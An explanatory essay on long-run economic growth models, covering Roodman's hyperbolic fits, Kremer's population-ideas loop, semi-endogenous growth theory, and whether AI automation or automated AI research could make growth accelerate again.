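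*A note on historical economic growth* concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any pattern. Roodman also objects that a sum of modes, taken literally, means that the seed of industry already existed two million years ago and has been growing at its modern rate ever since. Given these objections, the modes support only the modest inference that growth could jump to a much higher rate again, because it has done so before.

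### Roodman's model with random shocks

In the 2020 paper that supplied most of the figures in the previous section, Roodman returned to continuous acceleration but added random shocks to the equation. Shocks matter more under accelerating growth than under steady growth. If the growth rate depends on the economy's size, a plague that shrinks the economy also lowers the growth rate in every later year. An ordinary regression ignores these after-effects because it treats each deviation from the curve as an isolated error.

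The equation for output Y is

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y) dt + σ·√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth of the earlier sections. The second is a constant rate of loss or gain, δ. In the last term, dW is a tiny step of a random walk and σ sets the size of the shocks. Roodman borrowed this form from models of interest rates because it has an exact solution, and acknowledges that it may misstate the size of historical shocks. On simulated histories with a known B, the method's estimates of B were typically off by 0.05, compared with 0.14 for the kind of regression Kremer used.

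The estimate B = 0.55 in the first section comes from this model. Its standard error is 0.05, so it is eleven standard errors from B = 0, which would mean steady growth. With B = 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time the economy becomes 3.5 times as large.

Roodman then ran the fitted equation forward from 10,000 BCE many times. In one run the economy explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. Runs that start from output in 2019 vary much less. Their median explosion year is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the probability that the economy never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

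That last number takes the equation as given. It allows for bad luck but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong, and there are good reasons to think it is at least incomplete. Fitted to a series that begins a million years ago, the same model gives early humanity a 98 percent chance of never taking off at all. The median date also moves a great deal with the data:

| Data | Curve | Year of infinity |
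|---|---|---|
| World output, 2 million BCE to 2000 | Hanson's best hyperbola | 2004 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, De Long's figures | Roodman's model | 2022 |
| World population, 1 to 1958 | Von Foerster's hyperbola | 2026 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2000, Roodman's figures | Roodman's model | 2031 |
| World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Roodman's model | 2047 |
| World output, 1 million BCE to 2019, yearly after 1950 | Roodman's model | 2060 |
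| World population, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Roodman's model | 2175 |

*For Roodman's model the year is the median.*

Errors in the ancient figures affect the projected date of the explosion far less than recent data do. When Roodman shrank or enlarged the oldest figures almost threefold, with smaller changes to later ones, the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. Adding data for 2000 to 2019 made the date 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the period added.

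### How the model did on data it had not seen

For each observation, Roodman also fitted the model to only the earlier data and checked where the observation fell among the simulated paths. If the model were right, the observations would be scattered across the full range of paths, with no pattern from one to the next. World output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths starting in 1700. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the 1820 figure. Since 1960 the observations have been low, and the last four, from 1990 onwards, are all well below the middle. Growth therefore rose more suddenly in the Industrial Revolution than the model predicted, and it has been slower than predicted since the 1960s.

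The model failed recently because it calculates today's growth from the size of the economy, without using the economy's recent growth rate. Under the formula from the first section, t_c = 1 / (B × g₀), an explosion 28 years after 2019 with B = 0.55 would require growth in 2019 of 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent a year. If growth starts from its actual average of 3.7 percent instead, the explosion moves to 2068, and from 3 percent it moves to 2080.

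On a smooth curve with B = 0.55 that goes to infinity in 2047, the world economy would be almost 70 percent larger in 2026 than in 2019. It has actually grown about 3 percent a year, so it is roughly a quarter larger.

Roodman contrasts the 2047 result with the conventional expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, and uses the conflict to question both rather than offering 2047 as a plain forecast. Roodman takes the infinite result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could leap ahead, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. The fit only partly supports this reading. It is good evidence that growth has tended to rise with the size of the economy over thousands of years, but the misses since 1960 are evidence that this tendency has weakened or paused.

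### One transition or a long acceleration

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel argued that the Industrial Revolution could just as well have been a single change from slow to fast growth. Christiano defended continuous acceleration. Once both had set aside the figures for the years 1 to 1500, they disagreed about how complicated each explanation is, how plausible it was to begin with, and what happened after 1500.

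Christiano's first point was that a curve with three eras has about twice as many adjustable parameters as continuous acceleration, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Spreading prior probability over all the possible dates and growth rates of three eras also leaves very little for each particular combination. Christiano had fitted spliced curves to data simulated from a continuous, noisy process, and they looked fine there too.

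Garfinkel accepted that simplicity has some value but gave more weight to what historians know about how people lived. Mobile foragers cannot accumulate tools and buildings as farmers do, and farming economies lacked most of the energy sources, schools and research of industrial ones. It would be surprising if one equation with fixed numbers described all three. Industrialisation also began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, saw little technical progress. Christiano found the break between foraging and farming believable. But he replied that a long list of differences makes a sudden industrial break harder to explain, since all of them would have had to change at about the same time. Garfinkel answered that they apparently did, and that some of the changes probably caused others.

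The record after 1500 is the best evidence available, and Christiano thought it fitted the three-era curve terribly. World growth rose from 0.19 percent a year in 1500–1700 to 4.9 percent in 1950–73, falling only once, and slightly, between periods in the earlier table. That rules out a sudden step. But Garfinkel had in mind a transition lasting several centuries, which need not look like a jump from one steady rate to another. The early figures are also rough, and the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave population a one-time boost.

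A transition that takes 450 years looks exactly like continuous acceleration until it ends. Growth fell to 3.4 percent after 1973, as one would expect if the transition has ended, and Christiano agreed that the modern slowdown counts against continuous acceleration. The slowdown does not rule it out, however, because a noisy acceleration can pause for decades.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the modern period. If the chance of an acceleration depends on how many years have passed, the 11,500 years from 10,000 BCE to 1500 make up most of the evidence. Christiano thought it more natural to measure time in doublings of the economy. In Roodman's series, output doubled 7.4 times in those 11,500 years and 8.1 times between 1500 and 2019, so by this measure the period since 1500 makes up slightly more than half of the evidence.

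Some of the disagreement came from testing different claims. Garfinkel had mostly tested B = 1, the value that Kremer's theory implies, and Roodman objected that any B above zero leads to an explosion. When Garfinkel estimated B from population figures up to 1700, the plausible range was −0.2 to 0.5, just short of Roodman's 0.55. Because that range includes both steady growth (B = 0) and accelerating growth, the older data are not enough to determine which occurred.

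Garfinkel and Christiano disagreed less about whether growth could accelerate again than the length of their exchange suggests. Garfinkel thought that two past jumps, taken alone, would imply a better than even chance of at least one more. Christiano summed up the lesson of history as "maybe, maybe not". Roodman, who mostly sided with Christiano, still gave significant weight to the possibility that all the accelerations are behind us.

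They would differ more on how much warning to expect. Continuous acceleration from 3 percent would show up as decades of rising growth, but a new era might not. In Hanson's illustration, a new era raises the world growth rate by less than 0.4 percent of its usual value in 2040 and by 6 percent in 2041, so that growth of 4 percent would become 4.24 percent. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040.

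### Testing the curves on hidden data

Anyone with a spreadsheet can compare the curves for their own plan by hiding the latest part of the record, fitting several curves to the rest, and checking how well each one forecasts the hidden part. The hidden part should cover at least as many years as the plan, because a curve that forecasts well over five years may fail badly over thirty.

Suppose an analyst in 1960 has Roodman's output figures up to that year. Assuming steady growth, they might extend the average rate since 1913, 2.4 percent a year. Someone who believed the post-war boom had started a new era would instead extend the 1950–60 rate of 4.7 percent.

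A rough hyperbola takes two steps. Output grew by 0.045 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and 1500, when it was typically $21 billion (the geometric mean of the first and last values), and by 0.74 percent a year between 1500 and 1960, when it was typically $1,518 billion. The growth rate was 16.6 times as high when the economy was 72.5 times as large, so

B = ln 16.6 / ln 72.5 = 0.66

Extending the same relationship to the $8.4 trillion economy of 1960 gives growth of 2.3 percent in that year and an explosion about 66 years later. That happens to be 2026, von Foerster's year. The forecasts, in trillions of 1990 dollars, are:

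| Curve fitted to data up to 1960 | 1990 | 2000 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth at 2.4% | 17 | 22 | 34 |
| New era at 4.7% | 33 | 53 | 125 |
| Hyperbola with B = 0.66 | 21 | 34 | 232 |
| Actual output | 27 | 37 | 74 |

In 2000 the hyperbola was easily the most accurate of the three curves, only 7 percent too low. By 2019 it was by far the worst, at more than three times actual output. An analyst who ran the test only once, in 2000, would have picked the wrong curve for the next two decades. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates and checking the forecasts at several distances helps to avoid this mistake. The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. If a curve misses on the same side time after time, as Roodman's has since 1960, the misses are probably not due to chance. The fit must also exclude any information from the hidden years, which is why the example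 uses B = 0.66 and not the 0.55 that Roodman estimated with data up to 2019.

Even a perfect test needs a lot of data. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculated how many successive improvements an observer must see to tell steady progress from an accelerating loop of AI research. If each improvement is 10 percent and the growth exponent is the one they use for illustration, their formula gives about 29 improvements for a 5 percent error rate. By then the technology is already about sixteen times as capable as at the start. They assume an observer who knows the starting rate exactly and sees every improvement, which nobody studying the world economy does.

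The last step is to extend every curve that has not clearly failed and report how far apart they end up. From 2019, the sizes of the world economy relative to that year are:

| Curve | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth at 2.5% | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Steady growth at 3.4% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55, starting at 3.4% | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55, exploding in 2047 | 2.2 | no finite value |

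The projection in the bottom row is already far from what has happened. The other three nearly agree for a ten-year plan, but for a thirty-year plan the largest is twice the smallest. A jump to a new era should be a separate scenario alongside them, because the historical record doesn't determine its date or speed. Roodman noticed that averaging the curves gives an infinite forecast if the accelerating model has any weight at all, because one infinite value makes the whole average infinite. It is more useful to report the separate forecasts and how likely the analyst thinks each one is.

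## Finding out why growth sped up and why it then held steady

An analyst choosing between the curves in the previous section needs to know what caused the pattern they describe, because a curve is reliable only while its cause keeps operating. Von Foerster's hyperbola assumed that a larger population would always grow faster. But families in the leading economies had been having fewer children since about 1880, eighty years before von Foerster fitted the curve. Anyone who looked into the cause would have had good reason to doubt the forecast, even while population totals still matched it.

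The best-known explanation of the long acceleration is the ideas feedback loop, in which more ideas raise output, more output supports more people, and more people find more ideas. More output no longer leads to more people, and the forecast for the rest of this century depends largely on how growth proceeds without that link.

### Kremer's model

The loop starts from the fact that ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same one at once. Every farmer can use the idea of a plough, even though a single plough can work only one field at a time. An invention costs the same to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a large population gets more out of each one and also has more potential inventors.

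Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with the Malthusian idea that technology limits population. The model has a fixed amount of land, as in the study of English wages described earlier. With technology A, population L and land set to 1, income per person is

y = A / L^α

where α again measures the effect of crowding. When income is above the level ȳ at which births equal deaths, the population grows until crowding brings income back down. In the simplest version this happens at once, so that

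L = (A / ȳ)^(1/α)

growth rate of L = (1/α) × growth rate of A

If α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3 percent more people, each no richer than before.

Kremer then assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, however many others there are. If g stands for research productivity per person,

growth rate of A = g·L

Putting the last two equations together gives

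growth rate of L = (g/α)·L

A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Von Foerster had found that value by fitting a curve, but here it follows from assumptions about how people live and invent.

In Kremer's data, each additional billion people raised annual population growth by about 0.52 percentage points. That implies growth of 0.85 percent in 1900, when there were 1.6 billion people, close to the actual 0.83 percent. For 1980 it implies 2.3 percent, but actual growth was 1.8 percent.

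Growth might have sped up because technology itself accelerates further technological progress, regardless of population. Kremer calculated that, for this effect to match the historical record, each doubling of the technology level would have to make technology grow about eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

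The model doesn't imply that populous countries grow faster than small ones. A small country such as Belgium can use inventions from everywhere, so its own population hardly affects its growth. Populous countries can also be bad at research because of poverty or poor institutions. A fair test of the model would compare places that could not learn from one another.

### Regions separated by rising seas

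Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, melting ice raised the oceans and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, cutting these regions off from one another. If they began with similar technology and similar population densities, the largest region had the most potential inventors and should have advanced furthest by 1500, when Europeans had just restored contact with the Americas.

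The ranking matched the model's prediction. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about four thousand years after the sea cut them off.

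Kremer also used the model to predict population densities, choosing research productivity to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², c. 1500 | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts similar densities for Australia and Tasmania despite the hundredfold difference in area, because both populations were too small to produce much acceleration. But it underestimates the population of the Americas by a factor of more than six. It also matches the Old World only if research productivity is about six times as high as the world population series suggests. Kremer thought that poor estimates for 10,000 BCE and differences in land quality might explain part of the mismatch.

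If technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. This suggests a link, but a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The test's main advantage is that it relies much less than the regression does on the guesses about ancient world population that Guinnane and Garfinkel criticised.

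### Smaller families

The loop requires people to have more children when their incomes rise. But from about 1880, according to Davidson, people in the leading economies had fewer children as they grew richer. Demographers call the move from large families to small ones the demographic transition. Economists have suggested several reasons for it. When wages are higher, parents give up more income by spending time raising children, especially as women's earnings rise, and parents who want to educate their children may prefer to have fewer of them.

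In Kremer's fuller model, the change had to come eventually. Technology improves faster and faster, but there is a limit to how fast people can multiply, so at some point population growth cannot keep pace and income per person starts to climb. If people have fewer children above a certain income, population growth then slows, more of each improvement goes into income, and the acceleration ends.

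The change took a long time to show in world totals. By Roodman's figures, population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. But the world population growth rate kept rising until 1968, because death rates in poorer countries fell before birth rates did.

More output still pays for more machines, but with a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less than the one before, so more machines alone cannot keep growth accelerating. According to Davidson, capital and technology did not give increasing returns without extra people, so growth in frontier economies stopped speeding up and settled at about 2 percent a year.

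### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

The semi-endogenous theory of growth explains why growth could settle down instead of stopping. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, writes its central equation as

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

where R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can raise technology by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is positive, the same team achieves a smaller percentage each year.

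For technology to grow at a constant rate, the right-hand side has to stay constant. The factor R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of technology. The two cancel when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

With λ = 1 and β = 3, which is roughly what the data for the whole US economy suggest, technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent. If the number of researchers grows only as fast as the workforce, at 1 percent a year, technology grows by 0.33 percent.

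Both cases matter for the United States, because the research workforce has long grown faster than the workforce as a whole. Jones's rough accounting of growth in output per person since the 1950s is:

| Source | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
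| More researchers because of population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Only the last source can continue indefinitely, because years of schooling and the share of people working in research both have upper limits. On this account, most of the familiar 2 percent growth is temporary, even though it has lasted for generations.

However, the split between temporary and permanent growth is uncertain. Kremer used a similar equation but treated 2 percent technology growth as the permanent result of 1 percent population growth. In Kremer's model, technology therefore grows twice as fast as population in the long run, whereas in Jones's it grows a third as fast as population.

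The same equation can also account for the older acceleration. In a Malthusian world, A rises in proportion to L^α. If researchers are a fixed share of the population, Jones's equation then makes the growth rate proportional to L^(λ − αβ). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than αβ, even though ideas are getting harder to find. With λ = 1, β = 3 and α = 1/3, the exponent is zero and growth would have been steady. Kremer considered one third a generous value for α, and used one tenth in an example where capital also contributes to output. With α = 1/10, the exponent is 0.7, somewhat above Roodman's estimate of 0.55 from the historical record.

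### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The evidence that β is positive comes mainly from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They compared research effort with the growth it produced, for the whole US economy and for particular products and firms. For the whole economy, they measured effort as spending on research and similar investments, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. Effort measured this way has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or fallen, so growth per unit of research effort has fallen by a factor of at least 23.

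Their most famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while research effort grew by about 7 percent, so β is roughly 7/35, or 0.2. This is the lowest value among the cases Jones lists, which means chips needed the least growth in research effort for a given rate of progress. For corn and soybeans, β is around 6 or 7, so research effort has to grow six or seven times as fast as crop yields.

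One early response, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. A 2 percent gain is a much larger absolute improvement in a rich economy than in a poor one, so it may be unsurprising that it takes more work. But for the whole economy, with β at 3, even improvements of a fixed absolute size are getting harder to achieve.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, accept that research productivity has fallen but attribute part of the fall to a decline in researchers' average ability. The share of US workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, and the newcomers may be less able on average than earlier researchers. Earnings data support this. Graduates who left research had earned less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had earned more than the colleagues they left.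 Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college.

This decline would end once the share of workers in research stopped rising. Allowing for the decline makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high, which would raise the 0.33 percent in the numerical case above to about 0.6 percent. That is still well below 2 percent, and the correction depends on earnings being a good measure of research ability.

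*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct challenge. Instead of inferring the output of ideas from productivity growth, as Bloom and colleagues did, Fort and colleagues counted patents and matched them to all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period. A 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6 percent more patents in 1977 and 4.8 percent more by 2016. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth left over after accounting for patents declined.

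Earlier work had found that patents per researcher were falling, and Fort and colleagues find the same decline among publicly listed companies. These companies account for a shrinking share of US patents, so studies limited to them miss much of the newer research in software and services.

Patents cover only some ideas, and a patent does not equal a 1 percent gain in productivity. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, which would look much like Jones's theory at the level of the whole economy. If the cause is instead regulation or weaker competition, better policy could restore growth without more researchers. But until someone finds and removes the obstacle, the economy still needs ever more research to keep growing at the same rate.

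### Other explanations of the take-off

Several theories explain the Industrial Revolution without relying on Kremer's smooth acceleration. Roodman considers the most comprehensive to be the unified growth theory that Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000. It begins with a feedback loop between population and technology, similar to Kremer's. As technology changes faster, education becomes more valuable because educated workers cope better with new methods. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them more, and these better-educated children speed up technological change further. A single process produces stagnation, take-off and small families, with education partly making up for slower population growth.

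Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott proposed a simpler mechanism in 2002. Their model has two ways of producing goods, an older one that needs land and an industrial one that doesn't. Industrial technology improves for centuries before it is efficient enough to use. Once it becomes profitable, workers and capital move into industry, and income per person can keep rising because industry doesn't run short of land. This explains why crowding stopped holding incomes down, but the model assumes that industrial technology was improving all along and doesn't explain why.

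Luck plays a part in some other models. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura described an economy that can settle at either a low or a high income, so a large enough shock could push it from one to the other. Kremer objects that theories of this kind make few predictions about when the change should happen, and that they treat most of history as stagnation despite inventions such as the plough, the wheel and the compass.

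Institutions and energy explain where the change began better than Kremer's model does, because population alone cannot explain why Britain industrialised before China. Secure property and open scientific debate may have made each British inventor more productive, and steam power eased the pressure on land. Kremer's model can represent both effects, as increases in g or reductions in α. When Kremer left out the data after 1960, one test found a break around 1800, which he thought could reflect a rise in research productivity.

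These explanations are partly compatible. Population can explain the very long trend, while institutions and energy can explain when and where the rise was steepest. The evidence does not show how much each contributed, because there was only one Industrial Revolution to study.

### Why constant growth is harder to explain

Roodman argues that economic theory makes acceleration natural and steady growth strange, the opposite of how most people see them. If doubling all inputs, including technology, more than doubles output, and output feeds back into every input, acceleration follows easily. Constant growth requires the feedback to have exactly the right strength. With a fixed number of researchers, for example, Jones's equation gives constant growth only if β is exactly zero. Growth fades if β is slightly positive and explodes if it is slightly negative.

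Many standard models avoid this difficulty by assuming that technology grows at a constant rate. Davidson found this assumption in most of the papers he examined that project world output to 2100. These models reproduce the past century's growth well, but they don't explain why growth in the next century should be similar.

Jones attributes steady growth to population growth. People, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers, so populations naturally grow exponentially in a way that machines and ideas don't. Roodman thinks this is the most plausible source of constant growth, but points out that US population growth fell fourfold over two centuries while growth in output per person remained steady. Jones can reply that Americans use ideas from all over the world and that the share of people doing research has risen. But that would make the steady growth partly a coincidence, since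 several temporary sources of growth would have happened to add up to about 2 percent for decades.

Roodman concludes that the period of steady growth could be a century-long pause in an acceleration, or the beginning of a slowdown. That goes further than the evidence requires, because the break in the population link is a specific reason to think the old acceleration has stopped. The argument does more to weaken confidence that growth will stay at 2 percent, since nobody has a well-tested explanation of why it should.

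### Forecasts if nothing replaces the lost link

Unless something such as AI takes the place of the missing people, none of the main explanations predicts another long acceleration. They disagree about whether growth will hold steady or fade:

| Explanation | Growth in output per person at the frontier |
|---|---|
| Technology improves at a constant rate, as in Hansen and Prescott's model | About 2 percent |
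| Luck moved the economy to a better equilibrium | About 2 percent until another large shock |
| Better institutions or new energy sources | About 2 percent if their effects last |
| Unified growth theory | Steady if population levels off, slower if it shrinks |
| Semi-endogenous growth | Slow decline, towards zero once the number of researchers stops growing |

The slowdown that semi-endogenous theory predicts may already have begun. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. Growth in research employment slowed by a similar amount in the rich countries of the OECD, though most of that slowdown disappears when China and Russia are included.

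A shrinking population would have a more drastic effect. In 2015–20 women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population constant without immigration. Jones shows that if the number of researchers falls at a constant rate η, technology approaches a ceiling of

A₀ · (1 + β·g₀ / (λ·η))^(1/β)

where A₀ and g₀ are its starting level and growth rate. If technology is growing by 1 percent a year and the number of researchers begins to fall by 1 percent a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, the ceiling is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times the starting level. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet", in which living standards stop rising while the population dwindles.

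Countries could postpone stagnation for a long time by bringing more people into research. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide work in research, many talented people in China and India never get the chance, and in 2016 women still made up less than 12 percent of US inventors. Jones estimates that drawing on the talent of developing countries could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth over a century, and cites an estimate that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 points. Davidson considers stagnation highly plausible by 2100, but not certain.

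The decline would also be gradual. If growth in the number of researchers dropped from 3 percent to 1 percent tomorrow, Jones's formula implies that technology growth would take about 29 years to fall halfway from 1 percent to 0.33 percent. If growth in output per person fell evenly from 2 percent to 1 percent over thirty years, people would be less than 2 percent poorer after ten years than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, and 14 percent poorer after thirty years.

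## Testing whether AI could make growth accelerate again

Economic growth stopped accelerating when higher output no longer led to a larger population. Machines that can do people's work might make it accelerate again, since a richer economy can build more of them. Some economists and AI researchers ask what would happen to output if AI could do nearly every job. Others focus on AI research, which AI may take over long before it can run a hospital or a building site. In that case, AI progress would speed up first, and the rest of the economy might follow.

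### Workers that can be built

Suppose output Y depends on technology A, workers L and capital K (machines, buildings and so on):

Y = A · L^α · K^(1−α)

The exponent α is roughly the share of income that goes to labour, about 0.7. If the number of workers is fixed, doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^0.3, an increase of about 23 percent. Doubling it again adds another 23 percent but takes twice as much new capital, so an economy cannot grow for long just by saving. If it can build workers as well, doubling both inputs doubles output, and the larger output can fund the next doubling.

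Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how fast such an economy would grow. They assume that it saves a fraction s of its output and spends the savings on capital and on AI workers, which cost c dollars each. Technology doesn't improve at all. Workers, capital and output then settle at the same constant growth rate, which is proportional to s / c^α if little equipment wears out. Using figures for the United States, with 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, they found that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

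c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Combining this condition with the proportionality gives the growth rate at other costs:

| Cost of an AI worker | Growth per year, saving 20% of output | Growth per year, saving 30% of output |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | 9% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 19% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 45% |
| $5,000 | 65% | 97% |

The $15,000 row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's own rough cost estimate. They guessed that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Computer hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar, and dividing 3 × 10^22 by that number gives $15,000.

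This calculation assumes that AI software needs no more operations than the brain to do the same work. If it needs ten times as many, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth is 6 percent at the lower savings rate, which is twice the present world rate but far from explosive. Chips that wear out quickly would also reduce growth, because much of the savings would go into replacing them. Delays of a few years between investing and getting the new workers lower the predicted growth rate only slightly.

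Growth in the table's economy rises to a higher steady rate. It accelerates only if technology improves as well. Suppose output rises by 1 percent and people reinvest the gain. The extra workers and capital raise output by m percent, and the extra research raises it by r percent, where r is the returns ratio, λ/β in the ideas equation. If m + r is greater than 1, each round of reinvestment produces a larger gain than the round before, and growth speeds up.

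The data of Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. While people do the work, capital is the only input that can be built, so m is about 0.3. The sum of r and m is then 0.62, so each gain is smaller than the last. If AI can do all the work, m is close to 1, the sum is about 1.32 and growth accelerates. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that growth would still accelerate as long as m stayed above 0.68. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find, as they have in the United States, without preventing an acceleration. Whether AI can do nearly all the work matters far more, since a few tasks that only people can do might hold back the rest.

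### How the two reviews reached their probabilities

In 2020 Trammell and Korinek surveyed economic models of AI, whose outcomes ranged from a moderate acceleration to explosive growth. In 2021 Davidson reviewed how plausible explosive growth was, to check Cotra's forecasts of transformative AI. Cotra had estimated that AI had about a 50 percent chance of driving world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year by 2050, and an 80 percent chance by 2100. Those estimates would have to be wrong if economics gave strong reasons to expect 3 percent growth until 2100, but Davidson concluded that it does not.

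Davidson's first argument is that AI could restart the ideas feedback loop, with extra output funding more AI systems instead of supporting more people. This argument relies on the long historical record, so weaknesses in the ancient data weaken it too. The second argument avoids that problem by using models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century. When Davidson changed these models so that capital could replace labour, they typically predicted explosive growth. The third argument is that growth has sped up greatly in the past, nobody fully understands why, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another acceleration. That is a good reason not to put its probability near zero, but it doesn't show how high the probability should be.

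According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30 percent chance this century if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Their review keeps the arguments from growth models and adds one about the speed of automation. If automating the economy raised output tenfold over eight years, growth would average 33 percent a year. If it took thirty years, growth would average only 8 percent. The eight-year burst could meet the definition of explosive growth even if growth slowed afterwards.

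Erdil and Besiroglu also tightened that definition by requiring world output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent within a year, so that a quick recovery from a disaster doesn't count. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for human-made goods, and judged none conclusive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". The increase from Davidson's 30 percent is larger than it looks, because Davidson assumed that the AI would arrive, while their figure includes the chance that it won't.

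Both probabilities are the researchers' judgements of whether AI will be able to replace workers and whether the models would still hold if it did. The models only show what follows if AI can replace workers. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence because no economy has yet been able to build workers. The finding that such AI could accelerate growth is older than both reviews. They cite a 2001 model by Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about 40 percent, roughly the rate at which computers were improving.

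### When AI research speeds itself up

Since these reviews, attention has moved to AI research, which is unusually easy to automate because code runs at once and many results come back quickly. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) examines whether automated research could compress years of AI progress into months. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems. The paper estimates that companies could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of automated researchers in parallel.

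Whether this workforce would keep accelerating depends on the ideas equation. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets from a given amount of computing, and let E be research effort:

growth rate of A = E^λ · A^(−β)

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much effort. E is then proportional to A, and

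growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = λ − β. A 1 percent improvement in the software provides 1 percent more research effort, which speeds up progress by λ percent. The next ideas are also harder to find, which slows progress by β percent. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues' central estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.39 and B = 0.39. One estimate the paper cites has a 90 percent interval for r from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes both fading and accelerating progress.

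The range matters enormously. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months at the start, the figure Li and colleagues use for illustration, and that β stays at 1.01:

| Returns ratio r | Time until software is 1,000 times as efficient | Doubling time at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 11 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.00 | 3.7 years | 4.5 months |
| 1.39 | 15.5 months | 9 days |
| 2.09 | 6 months | under 2 hours |

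In the third row, the blow-up date, 1 / (B × g₀), is about 17 months away. By the bottom row the equation is no longer believable, since nobody expects researchers of any kind to design, train and test a new AI system in two hours.

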